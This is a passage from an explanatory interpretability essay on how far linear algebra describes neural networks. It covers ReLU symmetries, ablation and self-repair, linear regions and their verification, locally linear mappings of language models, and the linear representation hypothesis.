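The dot product in the middle measures the overlap between a direction that W₁ writes and a direction that W₂ reads. In the example, the only such directions with nonzero strength have zero overlap.

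Transformer layers add to the residual stream, so a linear version of two successive layers would be

$$(I+W_2)(I+W_1)=I+W_1+W_2+W_2W_1.$$

The last term is the later layer's response to what the earlier one added. Two layers can undo each other, as in the network trained to return its input, even though each matrix looks useful on its own. Multiplying out the brackets shows this for any number of layers.

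### A rotation that changes the function but not the spectrum

With an activation function between the matrices, there is no product to compute. A network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to show what goes wrong. Let

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad w_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad y=w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x).$$

The network computes |x|. For x = 3, the hidden layer receives (3, −3), ReLU turns that into (3, 0), and the output is 3. For x = −3, the hidden layer receives (−3, 3), ReLU turns that into (0, 3), and the output is again 3.

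Now rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees and adjust both matrices to match:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}\sqrt2\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad w_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&\sqrt2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix still has √2 as its only singular value, and the product w₂W₁ is still 0. But the new network sends input only to the first neuron and reads only from the second, so it outputs zero for every input. A rotation by 180 degrees turns W₁ into (−1, 1) and w₂ into (−1, −1), and the network then computes −|x|. The three networks compute different functions, even though their matrices have the same singular values and the same product.

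Studying the matrices one at a time is not enough because ReLU acts on each neuron's coordinate separately, while a matrix's spectrum stays the same under any rotation. In *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, Bökman and Kahl (2023) state exactly which changes of coordinates are compatible with ReLU. If R and S are invertible matrices and ReLU(Rx) = S·ReLU(x) for every x, then R and S are equal, and they only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number.

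To prove this, let x be −1 in place j and zero elsewhere. The right-hand side is zero, so column j of R can't contain a negative number. If x is +1 in place j instead, column j of R must equal column j of S. Now let x be 1 in place j and −c in place k. The right-hand side is column j however large c is, but on the left, any row with positive entries in both columns j and k becomes zero when c is large enough. So no row of R has two positive entries, and an invertible matrix with this property and no negative entries can only reorder and rescale.

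The permitted rescaling, by contrast, can change the spectra without changing the function. If we multiply the first neuron's input weight by 10 and divide its output weight by 10, the network still computes |x|, but the singular value of W₁ rises from 1.4 to about 10. So neither the spectra nor the function determines the other.

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), Godfrey, Brown and colleagues worked out which changes several activation functions permit. Without an activation function, any invertible matrix is permitted, while a sigmoid (a smooth S-shaped function) permits only reordering. They also tested the ReLU result on a small trained image network. They multiplied the weights and biases of one layer by a random matrix, froze everything up to that layer and retrained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. Random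 rotations reduced accuracy considerably more than random reorderings with rescaling. The later layers could undo the reordering and rescaling exactly, but no matrix applied after the ReLU can undo a rotation applied before it.

In another of their experiments, rotation also made an ordinary image network harder to interpret. Once each unit was a mixture of neurons, fewer units matched a recognisable concept. Mixing did not have this effect in two networks that had no activation function at that point.

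A transformer's residual stream has no ReLU acting on it, so its basis is arbitrary. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, found that the streams of independently trained transformers differed by an essentially random rotation, and that one matrix per pair of models was enough to map features from one to the other. This is further reason to doubt that such models share a subspace of weights before someone aligns their bases.

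The freedom is less complete in practice than in theory. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report that some coordinates of real residual streams stand out, and they tentatively attribute this to the Adam optimiser's use of a separate step size for each parameter. The two findings can both be true, because a coordinate may be unusual within one model without holding the same feature in another.

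For a single input, one can note which neurons ReLU leaves on and then multiply the matrices together. Some researchers also design networks whose nonlinear part can be multiplied out. Neither method works for an ordinary network across all inputs at once.

### Cutting every matrix of a small transformer

The rotation example is artificial, so it doesn't show whether trained networks depend as heavily on things their spectra leave out. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers to compute x + y, x·y and x² + y² modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to zero after 96. Each model saw half of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers, and all 15 training runs (three model sizes and five strengths of weight decay) ended with more than 97% accuracy on the other half.

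Xu then tried to rebuild the trained models from two compressed versions of the change in their weights. The first kept the 64 terms with the largest singular values from the change in each matrix. For the second, Xu treated all the weights as one long vector, recorded it at many points in training, found the main directions in which it had moved, and kept five of them. The table gives average accuracy over the three tasks for the weakest and the strongest weight decay.

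| Model size | Weight decay | 64 terms per matrix | Five path directions | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315,000 weights | 0.1 | 67.3% | 96.8% | 99.4% |
| 315,000 weights | 1.0 | 3.5% | 96.9% | 98.6% |
| 580,000 weights | 0.1 | 86.9% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| 580,000 weights | 1.0 | 3.3% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| 2.2 million weights | 0.1 | 74.2% | 97.3% | 99.1% |
| 2.2 million weights | 1.0 | 8.2% | 99.4% | 98.9% |

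Guessing would give about 1%. Over all 15 runs, the 64 terms gave between 3% and 87%, and the five path directions gave between 93% and 99%.

In the two smaller models, 64 terms are half of a matrix's full rank and account for roughly 90% of the change, measured by its sum of squares. Removing the other 10% ruined some models but not others. Stronger weight decay made the damage far worse but barely changed the shape of the spectrum, so anyone comparing the spectra would have expected the cut to damage the models about equally.

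The success of the five path directions shows that training moved the weights almost entirely within a few dimensions, and that these directions involve all the matrices together. Restoring the model from them is less impressive than it sounds. Each direction specifies a change to every weight, so five of them contain about five times as many numbers as the model. The path also includes the final weights, so a single direction, the whole change from the starting weights to the final ones, would restore the model perfectly.

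Xu also stacked the changes of the different matrices as rows of one table and took its SVD. Keeping half of the terms gave only 1–11%. We can learn little from this failure, because there is no reason to expect entries in the same position of different matrices to be similar.

The evidence is also limited because these are toy models of an unusually exact kind of task, and Xu left the embeddings and output layers at their trained values. Xu removed the weak terms from all the other matrices at once, so errors could build up from layer to layer. That may be why the outcome looks so different from the gains with LASER, which trimmed one matrix at a time.

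Removing directions from the space of all weights did separate the three tasks. Xu used the gradients of the addition loss to find the ten directions that mattered most for addition, then removed them from the trained weights. Accuracy on addition fell by 10 to 35 percentage points, while accuracy on the other two tasks changed by at most 1 point. So linear methods could be used to find structure in these models when they were applied to all the weights together.

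### When a component goes missing

Dependence between layers also complicates the most common way of testing what a component does, which is to remove it. Researchers call this ablation. They replace the component's output with zeros, with an average, or with its output on some unrelated text, and measure how much the model's answer suffers. They can compare the damage with the component's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the answer's logit through the unembedding matrix. (The word lists for singular vectors rest on the same projection.)

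McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that removing a layer usually did less damage than the layer's direct effect, even though removal may also disrupt the layers after it. They removed attention layers from a language model with 7 billion parameters while it completed factual sentences. Often a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses made up for about 70% of the loss.

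This model was trained without dropout, which would have been an obvious explanation for the redundancy. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so a network does better if it has backups for them.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the result to single attention heads, ordinary text and several families of models. The compensation was partial on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some there was hardly any, and on others the model did better without the head. They concluded that a single simple explanation was unlikely.

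One of their explanations needs no nonlinearity. Suppose a head adds 1 to the answer's logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 times whatever the head has written, for a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 rather than 1. This can look like another component repairing 70% of the damage, even though the neuron still multiplies the head's output by the same −0.7. In the formula for two linear layers, the neuron's response to the head's output is part of the term W₂W₁.

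Another explanation does involve a nonlinear step, the division by the vector's size in the final normalisation. If that size is S before the ablation and S′ after it, and no other component changes, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\,\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}\;-\;\frac{S}{S'}\,d,$$

where d is the direct effect of the removed head. Take a logit of 10, a head with d = 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02. The change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so normalisation alone has made up for 0.19 of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of the compensation, though they call the figure a rough one. It also explains why they saw compensation for heads in the last layer, which have no later layer to help them.

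### Does anything switch on?

A single ablation would not distinguish the neuron that always subtracts 0.7 from a true backup, which stays idle until it is needed. Linear algebra could describe the constant subtraction but not the idle backup. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied a component gradually to tell the two apart.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons turned out to carry just over half of the verdict. The researchers then set these neurons to chosen values on a scale where 1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on the partner statement and 0 is halfway between. At each setting λ they measured how much a later direction, such as another neuron or a singular vector, contributed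 to the verdict. A backup that switches on would give a flat line followed by a jump. Constant coupling would give a straight line,

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda.$$

Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of them, so they counteracted the main neurons in the intact model and did so less as the signal weakened. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted two intermediate settings fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model).

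The weights partly predicted the size of the slope, which tended to be larger where the main neuron's writing direction overlapped more with the later direction's reading weights (rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82). That overlap is the dot product from the formula for W₂W₁, so studying pairs of matrices recovers some of what studying single matrices misses. But the overlap did not predict the slope's sign, and therefore did not predict which directions would support the verdict and which would oppose it.

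The scale also helps explain why ablation results are so noisy. If a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner, the halfway point is 5, and setting the neuron to zero on the true statement puts it at λ = −5. This is far outside the normal range, and below −1 the responses level off and no longer follow the straight line.

This is good evidence against a switch, at least for these directions. It is weaker evidence for exact linearity, since many smooth curves look straight over a short range. It also comes from one task and from directions chosen because their word lists mentioned truth or falsehood. Older examples of backups don't settle the question either. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a head in GPT-2 small that contributes 0.07 to the right name in the intact model and 0.21 after the removal of the heads that normally supply it. The head appears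 to act as a backup, but two measurements can't show whether its contribution switches on or rises linearly.

### Layers that oppose each other in normal use

If compensation comes mostly from existing opposition, that opposition should be visible without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's output. The average cosine was about −0.2, whereas random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine within 0.016 of zero. The pattern was missing early in training and grew stronger as training went on.

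To check that one layer was responding to the other, they scaled a layer's contribution up or down before the next layer received it. The next layer's opposition rose and fell almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer's output in some cases pointed in the direction of the missing output, which is the compensation that ablation studies report.

They suggest that one layer adds several interpretations of a token and the next layer removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this. Whatever the reason, a word list taken from one layer's matrix may describe something that the next layer mostly removes. The opposition was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, which may partly explain why word lists from early layers of Gemma-2-2B poorly predicted the effect of adding a direction. GPT-2 was one of the two model families without this pattern. Much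 of the work on readable singular vectors used GPT-2, so those results may overstate how informative single matrices are in newer models.

### Removing several parts, and larger models

Testing components one by one can also miss redundancy. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports that, in small transformers trained to sort, removing certain components individually reduced accuracy by 3.1% on average, while removing them together reduced it by 43.8%. Such a gap can arise even if the components don't respond to one another's removal. For example, if two components each add 3 to the right answer's score and the best wrong answer scores 2, removing one leaves the right answer ahead, but removing both does not.

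Findings from a small model also may not hold for a large one. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed the heads that retrieve a name from earlier in the sentence in six Pythia models trained on the same data. They compared the models where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits to the right name's lead over the wrong one. The model with 410 million parameters made up for the whole loss and ended with a slightly larger lead, while the model with 12 billion lost about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits.

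Much of the difference came from heads that work against the right answer. In the smallest model, these heads lowered its lead by 1.1 logits, and much of that opposition disappeared along with the signal it opposed. In the largest, they lowered it by only 0.2, so there was little opposition to lose. The large model still had backups, spread over more heads. Holding 34 of them at their normal output raised the loss by another 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the remaining heads had been only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suspect that many of the individual responses cancel each other out.

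Rounding the same heads' weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory, had a similar effect: about 55% of the damage reached the output in the smallest model and 91% in the largest. These results all come from one task with sentences built from templates. But they mean that a weight matrix edit that seems harmless in a small model could do real damage in a larger one, even if it removes the same amount of signal from both.

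## How far does a linear description of one input reach?

No single matrix can replace a ReLU network on all inputs, but for any one input a single matrix is enough. ReLU either leaves a neuron's value unchanged or replaces it by zero. So once we know which neurons an input x switches on, we can swap each ReLU for a diagonal matrix D(x), with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. A network with two weight matrices then computes

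$$y=W_2\,D(x)\,W_1\,x,$$

and Satkiewicz (2025), in *Tapping Into the Black Box*, writes ReLU networks of any depth in this form. Take the two matrices from the first section, with ReLU between them. The input (3, −1) becomes (1, −1) after W₁, so the second neuron is off, and

$$W_2DW_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&6\end{pmatrix}.$$

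This matrix maps (3, −1) to (1, 3), which is the network's output. It also gives the correct output for (4, −1) and every other input that leaves the first neuron on and the second off. Together, these inputs form a linear region. The network has four linear regions because each neuron switches along a line through the origin, and the two lines cut the plane into four parts. The four matrices have ranks 2, 1, 1 and 0. In larger networks the regions are convex shapes with flat sides, as *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) describes. The linear description is exact throughout a region, up to its border.

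### Counting the regions

Ten neurons in one hidden layer have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 on-off patterns, but on a two-dimensional input at most 56 of them can occur. Each neuron switches along a line. The kth line crosses at most k − 1 earlier lines, which divide it into at most k pieces, and each piece cuts one existing region in two. Ten lines therefore give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions. For n neurons and d inputs the limit is

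$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i},$$

which is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 here and 15 for the network with three inputs and four neurons in the first section. The small number is due to the low dimension of the input. With ten or more inputs, all 1,024 patterns are possible, and even a small colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs.

The maximum number of regions grows quickly with depth. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) recounts an early result by Pascanu and colleagues that some network with two inputs and three layers of ten neurons has at least 1,400 regions. With two inputs, a single layer of 30 neurons can have at most 466. Results like this encouraged the view that deep networks are powerful because they have an enormous number of regions.

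But these are limits across all possible weights, and typical weights produce far fewer regions. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (2025) proves that very wide networks with one input and random weights have, on average, about as many regions as neurons. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) estimates about 7,000 regions for networks with four layers of 128 neurons, for which the theoretical limit is about 4 × 10¹⁵.

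Much less is known about trained networks, because counting their linear regions is very hard. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that even approximating the count is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers, under most definitions of a region, so a fast method is unlikely to exist. It also mentions evidence that training by gradient descent leads to comparatively few regions. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives exact counts, but its trained networks had only 22 hidden neurons.

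For someone studying one input, the number of linear regions near it matters more than the network's total. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) counts the neurons that could switch within a given distance of a data point. If there are C of them, at most 2^C regions lie within that distance. For some points C was zero, so one matrix described the network exactly throughout the neighbourhood, but these neighbourhoods were small.

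Crossing a border between regions may also change the matrix only slightly. If the second neuron in the example switches on, only the bottom right entry changes, from 6 to 7. This is one way a count of regions can overstate how nonlinear a network is, a concern that *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) reports from earlier work. Satkiewicz hypothesises that a simpler linear model underlies the many regional ones. In three pretrained classifiers, replacing the zeros and ones in D with gradual values, which gives less weight to neurons that are barely on, produced gradients with recognisable image features. This fits the hypothesis, but recognisable features are weak evidence about what a network computes.

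### The cost of many regions

The largest value of 2x − 3y + 5, when x and y both lie between −1 and 1, is 10. The coefficient of x is positive, so x should be 1, and the coefficient of y is negative, so y should be −1. Maximizing a linear function of a thousand inputs would take a thousand such choices, each independent of the others.

With ReLU, the coefficients differ from region to region, so a program that checks every on-off pattern of n neurons may have to solve 2ⁿ separate linear problems. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. No known method solves every NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

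One hidden layer is enough to see why. A standard NP-complete puzzle, 3-SAT, gives a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c" and asks for true and false values that satisfy all of them. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) is then 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds, so adding up one such neuron per condition counts the failures. A second output,

$$\sum_i\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i-1)\big],$$

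is zero only if every input between 0 and 1 is exactly 0 or exactly 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes both outputs zero. A program that could quickly check any ReLU network could therefore quickly solve any such puzzle.

This concerns the worst case, and many practical cases are easier. The algorithm of Katz and colleagues extends the simplex method, a standard method for linear problems. It lets some ReLU equations be temporarily wrong, repairs them one by one, and considers a neuron's "on" and "off" cases separately only when it has to. They applied it to prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, conceivable on/off patterns. They proved, for example, that a network always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with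 only 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

The leading tools now avoid much of the splitting by using linear bounds that hold across several regions. If a neuron's input z lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(z) lies between 0 and (z + 1)/2, whether the neuron is on or off. The network that computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is therefore at most

$$\frac{x+1}{2}+\frac{-x+1}{2}=1$$

for all x between −1 and 1, and one calculation has covered both of its regions. The bounds can also be loose. Two identical neurons with output weights 1 and −1 always cancel, but the same bounds prove only that their sum is at most 1. When the bounds are too loose, the tool splits a neuron and tries again. It never needs to split a neuron that stays on or stays off for all the inputs in question.

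*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108.

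The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 18 problems involved it, and some of those allowed changes to just one pixel. The two vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and their designers had simplified them to make verification feasible. People also chose the problems to suit a competition, so the 94% figure doesn't measure the success rate for networks in general.

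One set of problems came from six small image classifiers trained to make proofs easier, yet 2,994 of 60,000 checks on them did not finish within 1,000 seconds. Widening one classifier raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%. But the share of images for which α,β-CROWN could prove that the classifier stays correct under small pixel changes fell from 66.0% to 60.3%, and the share of unfinished checks rose from 6.6% to 14.3%. With larger pixel changes, widening barely changed the number of unfinished checks. Properties like these are also much narrower than most of what people want to know about a language model.

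### A matrix that reproduces one output

Most current language models have smooth activation functions, so they have no regions in which they are exactly linear, but a matrix can still reproduce their computation on a single input. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) uses the fact that each nonlinear step has the form A(x)·x, an input-dependent matrix times the input. Golden runs the model on a text, holds every A(x) at the value it takes there, and multiplies the matrices out. This extends the freezing of attention patterns and normalisation to the MLP layers. The result is one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's vector by its matrix and adding the results gives the model's final vector.

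Golden tested this on several families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. The relative error was about one part in a million in 32-bit arithmetic and one in a thousand in 16-bit arithmetic. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a later version of the work, reports errors below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic for models with up to 14 billion parameters. The error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise because the formula is an identity and only rounding error remains. The close match therefore confirms that the calculation is correct, but it is not evidence that the models are nearly linear.

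In fact some matrix always turns a given input into a given output. For any nonzero vector x and any vector y,

$$J=\frac{y\,x^{T}}{x^{T}x}\quad\text{satisfies}\quad Jx=y,$$

and this J has rank 1 (or 0, if y is zero). Neither an exact match nor a low rank is therefore remarkable by itself. Golden's matrices are more informative than this J because they come from the model's own weights and frozen terms, and they too are close to low rank. The later version measures this by the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them squared. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. A matrix with singular values 10, 0.7 and 0.7 also has a stable rank of 1.01, so such a number shows that one term is much stronger than the rest, but the weaker terms may still matter.

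The singular vectors can often be interpreted as words. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most" as the next word. The output directions of its matrices correspond to possible next words such as "most", and the input directions correspond to words like "bridge" and "Marin", along with others that have no clear connection to the text. In the early layers, the lists of corresponding words were unintelligible.

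A linear description that is exact at one input can be wrong at nearby inputs. The activation function f(x) = x·sigmoid(x), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is a simple example. At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881, so the frozen description multiplies the input by 0.881 and gives the exact output, 1.762. At x = 2.1, it predicts 1.850, but the true value is 1.871. Using the derivative at 2, which is 1.091, as the slope gives the correct value, 1.762 + 0.1 · 1.091 ≈ 1.871. The frozen slope is too small because it leaves out the change in the sigmoid.

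At x = −2, the frozen slope even has the wrong sign. It is 0.119, while the derivative is −0.091. Raising x from −2 to −1.9 lowers the output from −0.238 to −0.247, although the positive frozen slope implies an increase.

Multiplying the derivative by the input gives 1.091 · 2 = 2.18, not the actual output of 1.76. Golden likewise found that a model's ordinary Jacobian, which correctly describes the effect of small changes, was far from reproducing its final vector. In a bias-free ReLU network, the Jacobian and the matrix that reproduces the output are the same within a region, but in these language models they differ.

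The frozen matrix also depends on what one freezes. For the product x₁x₂ at (2, 3), freezing x₁ gives the matrix (0, 2) and freezing x₂ gives (3, 0). Both reproduce the output, 6, but only x₂ contributes to it in the first and only x₁ in the second. In a gated MLP layer, Golden freezes the factor that has passed through the activation function. Freezing the other factor would give a different decomposition of the same output.

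The frozen matrix describes the computation for one input and does not predict the model's output for a changed input. Golden acknowledges this limit and, in the later version, calls the models "pointwise" linear. According to Golden, the matrix would be extremely different even a short distance away, though this matters less for language because text consists of discrete tokens with nothing between them. But replacing one token with another is a large jump and can change every attention pattern after it. Each new text needs a new matrix, which takes about ten seconds to compute for eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B.

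In a small pilot experiment, Golden applied a matrix computed for one text to other texts. Golden mixed a middle-layer matrix for "The Golden Gate" into the processing of "Here is a painting of the", and Qwen 3 8B then described a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the matrix contains something about the bridge that later layers can use, but it may show little more. When one singular term dominates a matrix, its output has nearly the same direction for any input, so applying it is much like adding a fixed vector.

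### How much of the nonlinearity does a network need?

A frozen matrix is exact for one input. Another approach is to look for a matrix that is roughly right for all typical inputs, by permanently removing part of a network's nonlinearity and measuring how much worse the network performs.

Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff (2023), in *Nonlinear Advantage*, made channels linear in image classifiers and a small translation model. They gave the ReLUs of each channel an adjustable slope α for negative values, where α = 0 is ordinary ReLU and α = 1 is equivalent to no activation function. They then continued training with a penalty that pushed the slopes towards 1. In one 56-layer classifier, making many channels linear lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 89.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.9% to 68.3% on CIFAR-100.

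Accuracy depended on when the network was made partly linear. A version without shortcut connections scored 56.7% on CIFAR-100, and 54.8% after part of it was made linear. When the same channels were linear from the start of training, it reached only 45.3%. The two partly linear networks could represent the same functions, so some of the nonlinearity must have helped training find a good solution, even though the solution itself didn't need it. CIFAR-10 showed no such gap. The nonlinear core that remained was deeper for harder tasks.

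In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) measured the same thing in language models. Balogh replaced one MLP layer at a time with the matrix and offset that best matched the layer's outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The table gives the resulting rise in perplexity.

| Model | Cheapest layer tested | Most expensive layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.38% | 3.7% |
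| Pythia-160M | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% | 513.2% |

The figures for GPT-2 Medium leave out its first layer, and those for the three smaller Pythia models cover only five or six layers each. Many middle layers are evidently close to linear on ordinary text, but one layer of Pythia-2.8B is indispensable. Linear methods again look better on GPT-2 than on another family of models.

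The nonlinearity also matters much more for some tokens than for others, which an average doesn't show. In a middle layer of GPT-2 Medium, the replacement raised the loss by only 0.003 for the median token. For the worst 5% of tokens, the loss rose by at least 0.45, which cuts the probability of the correct token by more than a third. Balogh could not predict which words these would be. A list of words that needed the full layer in one set of Wikipedia articles was practically useless for predicting which words needed it in another set (a correlation of 0.04), so the need depends on context.

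The savings from replacing individual layers do not simply add up, either. When Balogh replaced twelve middle layers of GPT-2 Medium at once, perplexity rose by 246%, or by 72% after fine-tuning. Replacing any one of those layers alone raised it by no more than about 2.5%, and if these increases had only multiplied, the total would have been about 34%. One would expect this if each layer depends on fairly exact inputs from the layers before it.

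When Balogh replaced MLP layers with linear ones one by one and fine-tuned the remaining layers after each step, perplexity with five layers replaced was the same as in the original model. Balogh concludes that these five replacements did no harm and that some of the original MLP layers were harmful. But fine-tuning on Wikipedia text itself lowers perplexity on Wikipedia text, so the comparison should be with a fine-tuned model that keeps all its original layers. In a longer experiment, perplexity fell by 13.5% with four layers replaced and by 14.8% in a fine-tuned model with none replaced. Only a version that used learned gates to mix the linear and original layers did better, with a fall of 17.3%. This is evidence that GPT-2 Medium has more nonlinearity than it needs in some places, but not that removing all the nonlinearity there would improve it.

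The task matters as well. In *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), the full model scored 53.75% on ARC-AGI 1, a set of abstract grid puzzles, with one attempt per puzzle. The score fell steadily as the researchers weakened or removed nonlinear parts, and it collapsed when they removed the softmax from attention. Even replacing the gated activation function with plain ReLU lowered the score substantially. A layer that looks almost linear when a model predicts encyclopedia text may therefore be far from linear when the model has to reason.

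## Are a network's concepts directions in a vector space?

A network can compute nonlinearly and still represent its concepts as directions, as the small XOR network does. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that large networks do this in general. As an equation, a layer's activations h are

$$h=b+\sum_i f_i\,w_i,$$

where b is a constant offset, $w_i$ is the direction of feature i and $f_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. For any one text, nearly all the $f_i$ are zero. If "in French" has the direction (1, 0) and "legal text" has (1, 1), a French contract with strengths 2 and 1 gives 2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1) = (3, 1), plus the offset.

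The equation combines two ideas that Chris Olah separates in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). One is that each feature has one dimension. The other is that features behave linearly, so the vector for two features together is the sum of their vectors, and a stronger feature gives a longer vector. Olah considers the second idea much deeper. Most methods for studying networks could still work if a feature filled a plane, but not if the vectors for different features didn't add.

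The best-known early evidence came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen", but such arithmetic works unevenly. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, report that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. They add that researchers use the hypothesis in a strong form, that all features are directions, and a weak form, that some are. Known counterexamples refute the strong form, while the weak form is almost impossible to refute because one can always say that a failed feature wasn't among the "some". They propose testing one named feature at one layer of one model on one dataset, and stating whether the claim is that the layer contains the information or that the model uses it.

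### Reading a feature and changing it

The usual test of whether a network's activations contain a piece of information is a linear probe, a function w·h + c of the activations h. Researchers fit w and c on labelled examples and measure accuracy on new ones. In a model trained on the moves of Othello games, probes for whether a square held a black or white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers.

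The XOR example suggests why. A stone is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is Black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player to move is White. Colour is therefore the negation of XOR applied to ownership and turn, and no affine function can compute it from those two. The network did represent the board linearly, but the first researchers had tested for colour instead of ownership. This is encouraging for the hypothesis, although it also shows that researchers can always respond to a failed test by looking for another feature that passes.

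To test whether the model uses a direction, researchers change the activations and watch the output. A common recipe takes the average activations on texts with some trait, subtracts the average on texts without it, and adds a multiple of the difference v:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{with}}-\bar h_{\text{without}},\qquad h'=h+\alpha v.$$

This is called steering. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic used it to find "persona vectors" for character traits, starting only from a description of each trait in ordinary language. A negative α suppresses the trait, which could help when fine-tuning has introduced an unwanted one. Measuring activations along v can be used to monitor the trait. A later study made ten vectors, one for each end of each "Big Five" personality dimension, and found that they could be combined by addition.

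Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study that applied both tests to six traits, including truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal. In a model with 28 layers, probing and steering both worked best at layer 15. The existing proofs that training favours linear representations do not explain this result, because they apply only to the last layer.

A feature's probe and its steering vector can be different directions, although people often speak of "the" direction of a feature. In the example with French and legal texts, the probe (1, −1) reads French perfectly, since its dot product is 1 with the French direction (1, 0) and 0 with the legal direction (1, 1). But adding (1, −1) to the activations adds two units of French and removes one unit of legal text, because (1, −1) = 2·(1, 0) − (1, 1). The steering vector that adds only French is (1, 0).

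Yao, Li and Liu (2026) state the difference in general terms in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If a matrix A changes the coordinates of the activations, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe w has to become $(A^{-1})^{T}w$ to give the same readings. The two transform alike when A is a rotation, but not for most other matrices. Comparing a probe with a steering vector by the angle between them therefore assumes that lengths and angles in that space are meaningful. They may not be in the queries and keys of an attention head, because stretching the queries and shrinking the keys to match changes the angles but leaves every attention score the same.

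### Millidge's case for near-linearity

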